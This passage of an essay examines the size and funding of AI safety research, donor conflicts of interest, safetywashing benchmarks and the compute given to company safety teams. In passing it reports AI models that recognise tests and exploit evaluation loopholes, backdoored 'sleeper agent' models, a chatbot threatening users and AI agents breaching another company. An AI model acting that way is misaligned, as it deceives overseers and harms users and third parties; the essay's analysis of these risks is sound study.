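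ETO defines safety more broadly than the conference counts do. Its definition covers any research on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects, including work on bias, explanation and ordinary reliability, but leaves out most policy research and most work on privacy. ETO's share is still lower because it is a share of all English-language research on AI, a far larger total. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles from 2019 to 2024, about a tenth of that total, apply AI to medicine. Articles about training a system to read scans, for example, rarely discuss safety in any sense, and they are much less common at the three conferences.

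ETO has since published figures for 2019 to 2024 that imply a safety share of about 3%. It lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. It also lists 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, 25% of all AI articles, which implies a total of about 1.84 million. Some of the increase from 2% may not be real growth, because ETO had also improved its underlying data. Safety accounts for about 4.5% of AI articles with an American author and 1.5% of those with a Chinese author. But ETO also reports that Chinese safety output grew by 365% over the period, against 66% for American output, and its figures exclude research published only in Chinese.

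Counts of workers are rougher. A 2025 estimate put the number of full-time AI safety workers at about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The estimate came from a list of 115 organizations, whose staff numbers were guessed mostly from their websites. A researcher at one listed university center thought it had 18 technical staff rather than 10, and noticed that Chinese groups were missing. An employee of another center, listed as having 25 staff, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to AI safety. The list also included the AI Now Institute, which is better known for work on present harms and corporate power.

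The larger problem is that the estimate of 1,100 workers is closer to a count of the AI safety movement than of everyone doing the research. It counts people at organizations known for safety and leaves out most of the university researchers who wrote those 804 papers without a tie to the field's institutions.

| Count | What it covers | Meaning of "safety" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference count | Papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Narrow | 8.3% of papers in 2026 |
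| Silva | Main-track papers at ten conferences | Narrow | 6.4% of papers in 2025 |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Broad | About 2% of articles |
| ETO, later data | English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | Broad | About 3% of articles |
| Estimate of workers | Staff of 115 organizations, 2025 | Mixed | About 1,100 full-time workers |

If every paper at the three conferences is about either safety or capabilities, and every paper represents the same amount of work, then capabilities research would have received 11 times as much work as safety research in 2026 (10,980 papers to 999). In 2019 it would have received 299 times as much.

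The first assumption is clearly wrong, because the other papers include work on fairness, reliability and pure theory. If only half of them advance capabilities, the 2026 ratio falls to about 5.5 to 1. But if half the safety papers are really capabilities work under a fashionable label, the ratio rises to about 23 to 1. On any of these figures, safety research is smaller than capabilities research, but the gap has narrowed a great deal.

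The assumption that every paper takes equal work probably matters more. A paper that needed one graduate student counts the same as one that needed thousands of processors for months, and companies do not publish much of what they learn about building better models. The gap in money or computing power is likely to be wider than 11 to 1, but paper counts can't show by how much.

### Whether there is too little for the risk

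A small field may already be large enough. Few people study asteroid impacts, and that may be about right. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would do harm *L*, and a further research program would reduce that probability by a fraction *r*. The expected benefit of the program is then *p* × *r* × *L*, and there is too little research if that benefit exceeds the good that the same money and people could otherwise do.

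In a hypothetical case, a disaster that would kill a billion people has a 1% chance of happening. A research program that removed a hundredth of that chance would save 100,000 lives on average. If the chance were one in 10,000, the same program would save 1,000. If the research can't succeed, the program saves nobody, however likely the disaster is. So two people can agree on how many papers exist and still disagree about whether the research is undone, if they differ on how likely the disaster is or whether the research can succeed.

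Some people doubt that anyone can estimate *p*. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the prediction. If they are right, nobody can calculate whether there is enough safety research, but the people who allocate research money still have to decide.

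Better evidence comes from whether safety methods are keeping up with AI systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. This happened while the number of safety papers was rising fast, so the problem can outgrow the research even as the research takes a larger share of conferences. This evidence doesn't show how much research would be enough, but it is a reason to doubt that growth alone has closed the gap.

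### Studying systems that do not exist

The value of *r* raises the question of whether some science is undoable. Research on controlling future AI may be impossible with current methods, because nobody can experiment on a system before it exists. Once it exists, a failed experiment might be the disaster the research was supposed to prevent.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes the most pessimistic view and calls for more scrutiny of the alternatives lost to alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more narrowly that, as of May 2026, researchers could reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans. Misbehavior in those models is fairly easy to catch, because their intentions often appear in their written reasoning or their deception is obvious. A method that works on them may fail on a model that shows neither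 sign. Engineers usually respond to such failures by trying again, but that works only if they notice the failure and survive it.

Theory is one way to study a system that nobody has built. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which researchers test a system against a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people value. Catastrophic outcomes remained possible for a wide class of tests, even when the researchers in the model could enforce stronger guarantees than real researchers can. But the paper also gives an optimistic reading, under which it shows only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that anyone is likely to choose one. Results of this kind also apply to real systems only as far as the model resembles them, and that resemblance is in doubt.

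Most safety researchers now reply more practically, by studying the models they have. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), experimental research now dominates the field, mostly using large language models. These are the most general systems available, and developers already build AI agents around them. If future systems are developed from today's models, learning why today's models deceive people or ignore instructions should be useful later, much as studying mice helps medical researchers understand people.

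Such work makes measurable progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems themselves developed ways to reduce ten known failures. The comparison group was 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical safety research and a paper on the failure in question. A substantial amount of safety research can therefore be done, and some of it may soon need few people.

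The same paper states that it covers only failures that existing benchmarks or automated tools can measure, and that it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI systems doing research would do worst on problems that have no clear test of success, where they might produce convincing work with systematic errors that people overlook. The research that matters most for more capable systems may therefore not be the easiest to automate.

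Researchers can already run experiments that approximate supervising an AI system more capable than any human. One proposal in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* uses questions that experts can answer and non-experts cannot. Researchers give the non-experts a method for supervising an AI system that knows more than they do, and the experts judge whether the method helps them do better. The non-experts represent humanity supervising a system that outperforms everyone. The comparison is imperfect because the system in the experiment may not be trying to deceive them.

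AI safety research therefore includes both undoable and undone work. Guaranteeing that a much more capable system will stay under control looks undoable with present methods. Better tests, ways of supervising stronger systems, and studies of how well results carry over from weaker models to stronger ones are doable, though they may still be undone, and they may eventually bring a guarantee closer. An advocate who seeks money for this doable work has a much stronger case than one who promises the guarantee.

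### When a call for research supports a failing policy

Frickel and colleagues argued that regulating chemicals one at a time leaves policy permanently behind, and the same could happen with AI. Evaluators test a model before its release, but by the time they understand it well, a more capable one has replaced it. Testing is more manageable for AI in one respect, because there are only a few leading models at a time, compared with many thousands of chlorinated substances. But if a model can recognize a test, more tests of the same kind may teach evaluators little.

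Casper and colleagues show how a reasonable demand for evidence can delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of action on climate change later made similar arguments. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on AI safety in 2024, he said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

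A rule of waiting for evidence gives more weight to harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues say this record helped engineers discount warnings. Safety researchers can contribute to the same problem without meaning to. When they say the risks need more study, a company can agree, pay for some of it, and keep building.

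They propose regulating first to gather information, and list 15 policies that would help governments and outside researchers identify and study risks. One of their examples shows why grants alone are not enough. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organizational choices behind it.

Not every request for evidence is a delaying tactic. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm, but governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work. The effect of asking for more evidence depends on what the policy allows in the meantime. If companies may release a system until somebody proves it dangerous, and nobody can yet do the research that would prove it, then calling for that research in effect lets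 them release it. Reversing the burden of proof, as Greenpeace wanted to do for chlorine, would not make the research any easier. A company might be unable to prove a much more capable system safe before building it, and the rule would then work as a ban until the methods improved.

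## AI safety's wealthy backers and what they do to its agenda

AI companies and governments fund some AI safety research, but a small number of rich people have funded much of the work at organizations devoted to it. These donors' next gifts will likely come largely from shares in the companies that the research examines.

### From small donors to large foundations

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened in 2000 and was one of the first organizations to work on AI safety. It relied on gifts from a few technology entrepreneurs and from readers of its online essays, and in most years of its first decade it raised well under a million dollars. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, became one of the field's larger early donors and co-founded research centers on extinction risk in Britain and the United States. In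 2015 Elon Musk gave one of them, the Future of Life Institute, $10 million for research grants.

These donors were rich, but few people in universities or the AI industry shared their worry. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs what is now the field's largest funder, recalled that about ten years ago people found the organization's interest in AI risk very strange and asked why anyone would care. His colleagues replied that a catastrophe was unlikely but would matter so much that it deserved attention anyway.

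Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The money went to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The purpose was to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. OpenAI has since become one of the companies whose systems most worry safety researchers.

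In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund, which aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year. Some people left their jobs to start AI safety projects that relied on this money. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and many of the promised grants were never paid. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the field's finances, estimates that AI safety lost roughly $32 million a year in grants, and says the field then depended even more on its remaining large donor. The funding collapsed because Bankman-Fried had misused his customers' deposits, not because of the quality of the research. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

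### How much donors give now

In mid-2026, a supporter of AI safety compiled an overview of the field's funders, mostly from public information. The overview covers only their giving to AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns part of OpenAI | None | $250 million |
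| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for by Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $15–30 million | $50–65 million |
| Total | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion |

The compiler warns that many of these figures are best guesses and that the same money can appear in two rows, for instance when Coefficient funds a smaller grantmaker. Longview's forecast assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first. Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only the grants it made public.

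Coefficient's forecast for 2026 is probably too high. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes. About half of that will go to global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The other $1 billion or so has to cover AI safety, animal welfare and everything else. But even at $600 million, Coefficient would still give far more to AI safety than anyone else.

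By the overview's figures, Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. Other estimates of its share range from about a third to more than half, presumably because they count different kinds of funding. Some organizations rely heavily on Coefficient. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures progress in AI, lists $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 on its donor page, *Support us*.

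AI safety is now short of people to assess grants as well as money. Coefficient's team for technical safety research made about $40 million in grants in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, after growing to three grant investigators. A member of its staff judged that the average dollar did about as much good as before, so good projects had probably gone unfunded earlier because nobody had time to assess them. This is a weak example of undone science, because nobody who controls research opposed those projects or thought them worthless, and the field's own supporters could have funded them by hiring sooner.

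### Philanthropy beside company spending

A year's donations to AI safety are far smaller than the sums a single AI company can lose or raise in a year. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, put Anthropic's 2026 losses at more than $80 billion, about 44 times the overview's total for all safety philanthropy. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors paid about $119.5 billion for its shares in November, including shares sold privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies.

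This comparison shows that donors cannot outbid the companies. If an experiment needs the same computers or engineers as a new commercial model, no foundation can pay the market price for long.

But the ratio of 44 to 1 is weak evidence of whether safety research has enough money. A company's losses are a poor measure of its research budget, since much of its spending goes on serving customers and some losses exist only on paper, such as the cost of giving shares to employees. The philanthropic total leaves out government spending and the companies' own safety research, which may be large. Safety research may also be cheaper than developing models, since a theorist needs little more than a salary and an experiment on an existing model costs far less than training a new one. The ratio would be alarming if the two kinds of work cost the same and produced results at the same rate, but nobody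 has shown that they do.

### Wealth from AI shares

Donors may soon have much more to give as AI companies go public. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. On June 8, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). In August, its finance chief told staff that it was aiming to list in 2027 but could do so earlier (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*).

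Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money at Anthropic. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. About half of its employees take part in a donation program, in which the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge. The pledged and added shares were worth perhaps $70 billion. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

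Little of this money is available yet. Most holders cannot sell their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders may have to wait as long as a year to sell some of theirs. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend gifts at any time but never require them to. The company has set no timetable for its own fund. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending charitable money well is hard and does not happen automatically.

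Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, either. Anthropic has promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, and the first gifts went to a food bank, two organizations that help homeless people, and a toy program. AsiaOne reports that at least one founder plans to give to a savings program for American children. If the owners of the first two sources gave away a tenth of their $144 billion every year, and a tenth of those gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.4 billion a year, nearly as much as all donors may give it in 2026. If only a hundredth of the gifts went to AI safety, it would receive $144 million a year, less than half of what Longview expects to direct this year.

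The amount also changes daily. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and were at $87.64 two trading days later. Over that period, one estimate of the charitable total, which leaves out the founders' pledges, fell from $156 billion to $144 billion. That $12 billion drop is more than six times what all the funders in the table expect to give this year.

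TNW concludes that if AI shares fall, the money for examining AI companies will shrink just when the case for examining them gets stronger. That depends on why the shares fall. If an AI system caused a disaster, investors might sell and the need for scrutiny would grow, but if progress had stalled, scrutiny might matter less. Foundations can also reduce the effect by selling shares early and spreading their grants over many years. Still, the FTX collapse is a fair warning for any organization that plans to hire based on promised donations of shares.

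### The breast cancer charity

A movement can be well funded and still leave important research undone. Sahra Gibbon, one of Frickel's co-authors, saw this at a well-known British charity that raises money for breast cancer research. She did fieldwork there from 1999 to 2001 and in 2005 and 2006, reading its publicity, attending its events, holding five focus groups and interviewing more than 45 of its fundraisers, advocates, scientists and staff.

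Over two or three decades, breast cancer patients and their supporters had raised awareness of the disease, spoken up for women's rights and corrected some of the neglect of women in medical research. Despite this apparent success, the people Gibbon met mostly did not challenge what scientists chose to study. One woman read about the charity's £1,000 fundraising challenge in a magazine during her chemotherapy and felt a need to put something back. She raised the money, received a certificate and an invitation to the research center, and went on to volunteer as a proofreader, which she said had given her a whole new life.

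Fundraising of this kind paid for basic genetics research, which supporters saw almost as a means of salvation. Very few of the women thought they should influence the charity's research priorities, and several worried about "stepping on the toes of the scientists." One doubted that laypeople could contribute much to deciding what to study. Many regarded the charity's science as a gold standard, and some feared that training patients to have a say would lower that standard. A few wanted scientific training so that others would take them more seriously.

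Frickel and colleagues trace this deference partly to the history of British cancer research, which had depended on charitable gifts since the early twentieth century. Charities presented it as a war that scientists would win by finding a cure. Most breast cancer research concentrated on women's genes and habits, so individual women were left to manage their own risk. A smaller group of activists wanted to know whether pollution and industrial chemicals caused some of the disease. Some campaigners with similar questions in the United States allied with environmental justice groups, while those in Britain had little influence within the breast cancer movement.

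So one part of the movement saw the research as undone science, while the majority sided with the leading scientists and saw the same research as negative knowledge. Frickel and colleagues suggest that mainstream research may have "captured" part of the movement, whose advocates then supported the experts' priorities, though the paper describes no bribe or threat. The women admired the scientists and were grateful to them, and their gifts supported an agenda they had never been asked to judge.

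The study covers one charity, and people who wanted to challenge scientists may have joined other organizations. It also does not show that the women's deference caused the shortage of environmental research. Scientists had other reasons to prefer genetics, since they had identified two important breast cancer genes in the mid-1990s, whereas a person's exposure to chemicals over decades is very hard to measure. But the case does show that members of a large, wealthy movement can disagree about what research is missing, and that the richest part of the movement may not ask for all of it. Frickel and colleagues add that scientists might close the gap themselves, because geneticists had begun to study how genes interact with the environment.

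### How far AI safety resembles the charity

In AI safety, the counterpart of genetics research would be technical research on models, such as interpretability and alignment training. In both, researchers look for the danger inside a woman's body or an AI system and hope that experts can fix it. The counterpart of research on environmental causes would be research on the conditions that produce dangerous systems, such as competition between companies and the laws that allow them to release what they build, and on whether some systems should be built at all. Activists who want governments to halt development of the most powerful AI sometimes say that the field's funders ignore them in favor of technical work.

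The parallel fails in several ways, and some of the differences make AI safety look better:

- The charity raised its money from many ordinary donors. A few people supply most of AI safety's philanthropic money, so one person changing their mind matters much more.
- The charity's donors left the agenda to scientists. Large AI safety funders employ specialists, choose topics and look for people to work on them. If anyone's priorities win, they are more likely to be the donors' than the researchers'.
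- Breast cancer genetics was already prestigious when the women supported it. AI safety was outside mainstream science when its donors began.
- The neglected activists in Britain had no rich patron. Tallinn's stated priorities for his fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and ways to switch systems off.
- A woman who raised £1,000 for the charity could expect no profit from breast cancer. Some AI safety donors are rich because AI companies are valuable.

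The last difference is the most serious, because donors to AI safety may have a financial reason to avoid some questions. The charity's supporters had no such reason to avoid a question about pollution, and it still went largely unasked.

### The capture argument

Critics of AI safety philanthropy argue that many of its donors own shares in AI companies, or expect gifts from people who do. Those shares would lose value if research led a government to stop a company from building its next model. Researchers know who pays them and who might pay them next. So even if no donor ever forbids a topic, the critics conclude, researchers will choose projects that make AI development safer over projects that might end it.

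It is at least partly true that AI safety's wealthy backers hold shares in AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*. That removes their private gain from the stake, but if the non-profit gives its money to charities, those charities will still have more to spend when Anthropic does well. The couple's older fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds large AI models.

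*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also points to personal ties. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. The essay compares AI safety with drug research. When a drug company pays the institute that evaluates its drugs, people recognize a conflict of interest and expect disclosure, independent review and competing sources of money. The essay says AI safety has none of these safeguards.

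*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay posted on a forum for effective altruists, describes regulatory capture that works through philanthropy and stresses that nobody planned it. This version is more plausible than a conspiracy but also harder to disprove. Avoiding a topic because of funders confirms the argument, but if researchers write about that topic, a critic can say they avoided another. To be useful, the argument has to make predictions in advance. If it is right, funded researchers should be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass their patrons' companies, and grantees should change their priorities when their funder does.

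### Who paid for an outside investigation of OpenAI

A recent case allows a partial test. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, took part as a METR contractor. They worked at OpenAI for six days in all and published their findings on August 26. They state in their report, quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, that they took no payment from OpenAI.

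People with interests in AI companies helped to sustain the organizations behind the investigation, though OpenAI did not pay for it. In November 2025, Coefficient gave Redwood a grant of $36,566,000. TNW describes this as the grant that bought the investigation, which slightly overstates its role, because Greenblatt was working under contract to METR at the time. But without its donors, Redwood might not have existed to lend him. Berger told Smith that organizations like it "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support."

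METR has rules against the most obvious conflicts of interest. It says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts that remain. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the British government's AI Security Institute and pooled funds at Longview, and it has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. So *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is wrong to say that the field has no safeguards like those used in drug research. But METR adopted these rules itself, and no law requires other evaluators to do the same.

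METR has also become stricter about gifts from individual employees of AI companies. Barnes earlier wrote on METR's behalf, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that it was open to such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's present ban will rule out many of the gifts that Anthropic's listing may produce. The ban will be harder to apply when gifts go through a pooled fund, where employees' money can mix with other donors' money.

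The investigation counts against a simple version of the capture argument, since researchers who depended on donors with stakes in AI publicly examined an AI company's serious failure. But it is an easy test, because the patrons with the closest ties to an AI company were tied to Anthropic, and the investigators were examining its rival, OpenAI. Bad publicity for OpenAI would do an Anthropic shareholder little harm and might even help. An equally serious incident at Anthropic, investigated by people who depended on money from its shares, would be a much better test of whether patronage affects what researchers are willing to publish.

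The case also suggests that access may matter more than money. The investigators needed OpenAI's permission to enter its offices and see its records. METR also gets free use of AI models from several companies, and it calls this significant. A company that disliked an evaluator's conclusions could refuse to cooperate next time, and donors could not replace the lost access. An evaluator may therefore have reason to stay on good terms with companies even if all its funding comes from people with no stake in AI.

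*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* takes this worry further. Its author, who shares the fear of human extinction, argues that evaluations have become the safety community's flagship project and ended up helping the companies. As with calls for more evidence, much depends on what the law allows in the meantime. The author has a point wherever the law lets a company publish a worrying result and release the model anyway.

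### When funders change a movement

Political scientists have studied cases in which funders changed what a movement worked on. Megan Ming Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) describes "movement capture" at the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). In the early twentieth century, the NAACP focused mainly on lynching and mob violence. It was short of money, and in the 1920s it turned to the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation. Francis argues that the fund used its influence to shift the NAACP's focus from racial violence to education.

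The lawsuits that followed helped end legal segregation in American schools, so capture can lead a movement to do valuable work. But the NAACP focused less on protection from violence, which black Americans still needed. A charge of capture requires the kind of evidence found in Francis's case. The NAACP had an agenda, it depended on a funder who wanted a different one, and the agenda changed in the funder's direction.

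Evidence of this kind is harder to find in AI safety. Many donors and researchers came from the same small circles and read the same essays, so when they agree, the donors may have picked people who already shared their views. Such choices can still leave other views short of money, but they do not mean that anyone abandoned a question to please a donor.

The best evidence comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which by early 2025 had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could have feelings, and organizations tied to the rationalist community, such as MIRI. Groups that relied on it had to find other money or shrink. This shows that one donor's choice can reshape the field, but it doesn't show that the donor was protecting shares. Reputation seems to have been a bigger concern. Other funders have filled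 part of the gap. Longview now runs a fund for work on digital minds, and Macroscopic supports research on AI welfare. Having several large donors makes the field harder to capture, unless they all became rich in the same way.

American law also steers donors, regardless of their investments. A private foundation may not fund political campaigns and has little room to fund lobbying. It can easily pay for a study of how to make a model honest, but not for a campaign to ban the model. AI companies have more freedom, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards. Activists who want stricter safeguards than Anthropic supports will probably have to raise money elsewhere.

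A direct test of capture would compare the topics of safety papers that do and do not acknowledge these donors. If donors steer the field towards work that companies like, the papers they support should address questions that are awkward for companies less often. The three-conference count recorded both topics and ties to funders, so this comparison should be fairly easy. Donors can hardly have captured the whole literature, since most authors now seem to work without their support. They have much more influence over non-profit evaluators and think tanks, which have few other sources of income.

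### Safetywashing

Companies can also profit from safety research that mostly improves their products. The study of harmlessness benchmarks that Casper and colleagues cite is part of the research on "safetywashing," in which a company or researcher presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. The best-known paper, *Safetywashing* by Richard Ren and colleagues (2024), tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with capability.

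Ren and colleagues gave many language models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so they used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine each model's results into a single capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models almost always score as safer, while a correlation near 0 means that the benchmark measures something that capability alone does not provide.

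Scores on many benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, correlated closely with capability. Scores on others, such as tests of social bias and of resistance to prompts designed to make a model misbehave, did not. More capable models tended to look less safe on tests of dangerous knowledge because they knew more that could help an attacker.

A safety benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability can still measure safety, since a model that understands medicine better may give safer medical advice. But companies will improve these scores anyway, because customers pay for capable models, so a donor who funds research to raise them adds little. Such research can become common without any pressure from donors, because researchers often choose benchmarks that are easy to run and on which their method shows an improvement.

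The study also poses a problem for the capture argument. It was led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder. The researchers criticized tests used by other safety researchers and by the companies, and proposed that the field stop counting improvements as safety progress when greater capability alone explains them. Open Philanthropy's money therefore helped pay for some of the best evidence that part of the field was measuring the wrong thing.

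### Berger's reply

Berger thinks rich donors are well placed to pay for this work. He told Smith that setting limits on AI is a natural job for philanthropy because governments move more slowly, and that people might not want companies to regulate themselves. The United States, Britain and other countries have set up AI safety institutes but have struggled to keep their staff. Berger thinks donors can train people and build expertise until governments are ready to use them.

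He also argues more generally that markets supply what customers will pay for and democracies supply what most voters want, so philanthropy should fund causes that have a strong ethical case but lack both customers and a majority. He includes farm animal welfare and global health among these causes. When pressed on why Coefficient does not spend more on protecting American democracy, he answered that many other people already do. Other foundations could say something similar about research on AI's present harms, which some of them support.

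Berger rejects the idea that his organization is the "Anthropic Foundation," and Coefficient's grants partly support him. It gave Redwood $36.6 million for research on control and on models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Control is also among the rarest safety topics at the main conferences. A donor who wanted only to please AI companies would have had little reason to fund control research, which starts by assuming that the companies' products may be working against them.

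But Berger's principle leaves open who should decide what is neglected. Coefficient makes that judgment for its own grants, and people who think it has overlooked something cannot vote it out or take their business elsewhere. The residents of Norco also had a strong case for research that neither the market nor the state would fund, but no billionaire agreed with them. Berger says a minority view may deserve research money, but under private giving it gets that money only if a rich person shares the view.

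The reply is also weaker against conflicts of interest than against the charge that donors fund strange causes. It is a reason for someone other than a company or government to pay, but a donor whose fortune consists of AI shares is not fully separate from the companies. Donors could reduce the problem by selling those shares before making grants, or by giving the money to independent bodies that choose the projects and publish their reasons. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns, has not yet done either, but the company has promised to say more about how the fund will be run.

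## Whether safety staff inside AI companies have power over research

Donors can pay for a study of AI but cannot order a company to run one. Safety staff at the companies may look better placed, since they have the models, the computers and colleagues who understand both. How much they can do depends on whether they can choose what to study, get the computing power and data to study it, publish the results, and delay a release when the results are bad. Delaying a release matters because a study of a product's dangers loses much of its value if the company releases the product first, though it is not strictly a power over research.

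### Choosing topics

Company researchers wrote many of the papers that set AI safety's research questions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), most of whose authors worked at Google or OpenAI, turned a general worry about accidents into a list of research problems. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system by having people compare pairs of its attempts and rewarding the kind they preferred. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) described models trained to behave well until a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. Most safety papers at the main conferences now have no known tie to the companies, so the companies' influence comes more from a few widely read papers than from the number they publish.

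Staff seem to have the most freedom where their interests and the company's coincide. For example, training from human preferences became one of the main steps in making ChatGPT follow instructions. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. They identified three topics that had few or no papers and that they did not expect the companies to gain much more reason to pursue: how several AI systems might fail together, how to design systems to be safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them.

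Anthropic has since published a good deal on model organisms, so commercial incentives do not fully determine what AI companies research. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and founders can assign a whole team to a topic that a junior researcher would have to argue for.

### Computing power and data

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to this.

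The team got its computing power from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely refused this team's requests. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

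The promise was so vague that OpenAI could have argued that it was not yet broken. One source said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's brief summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is a share of the same total, it fits the last of those schedules. But OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it and before the bulk would have been due.

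The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said a shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute." Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work. The sources agreed that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough standing to win an argument about computing power.

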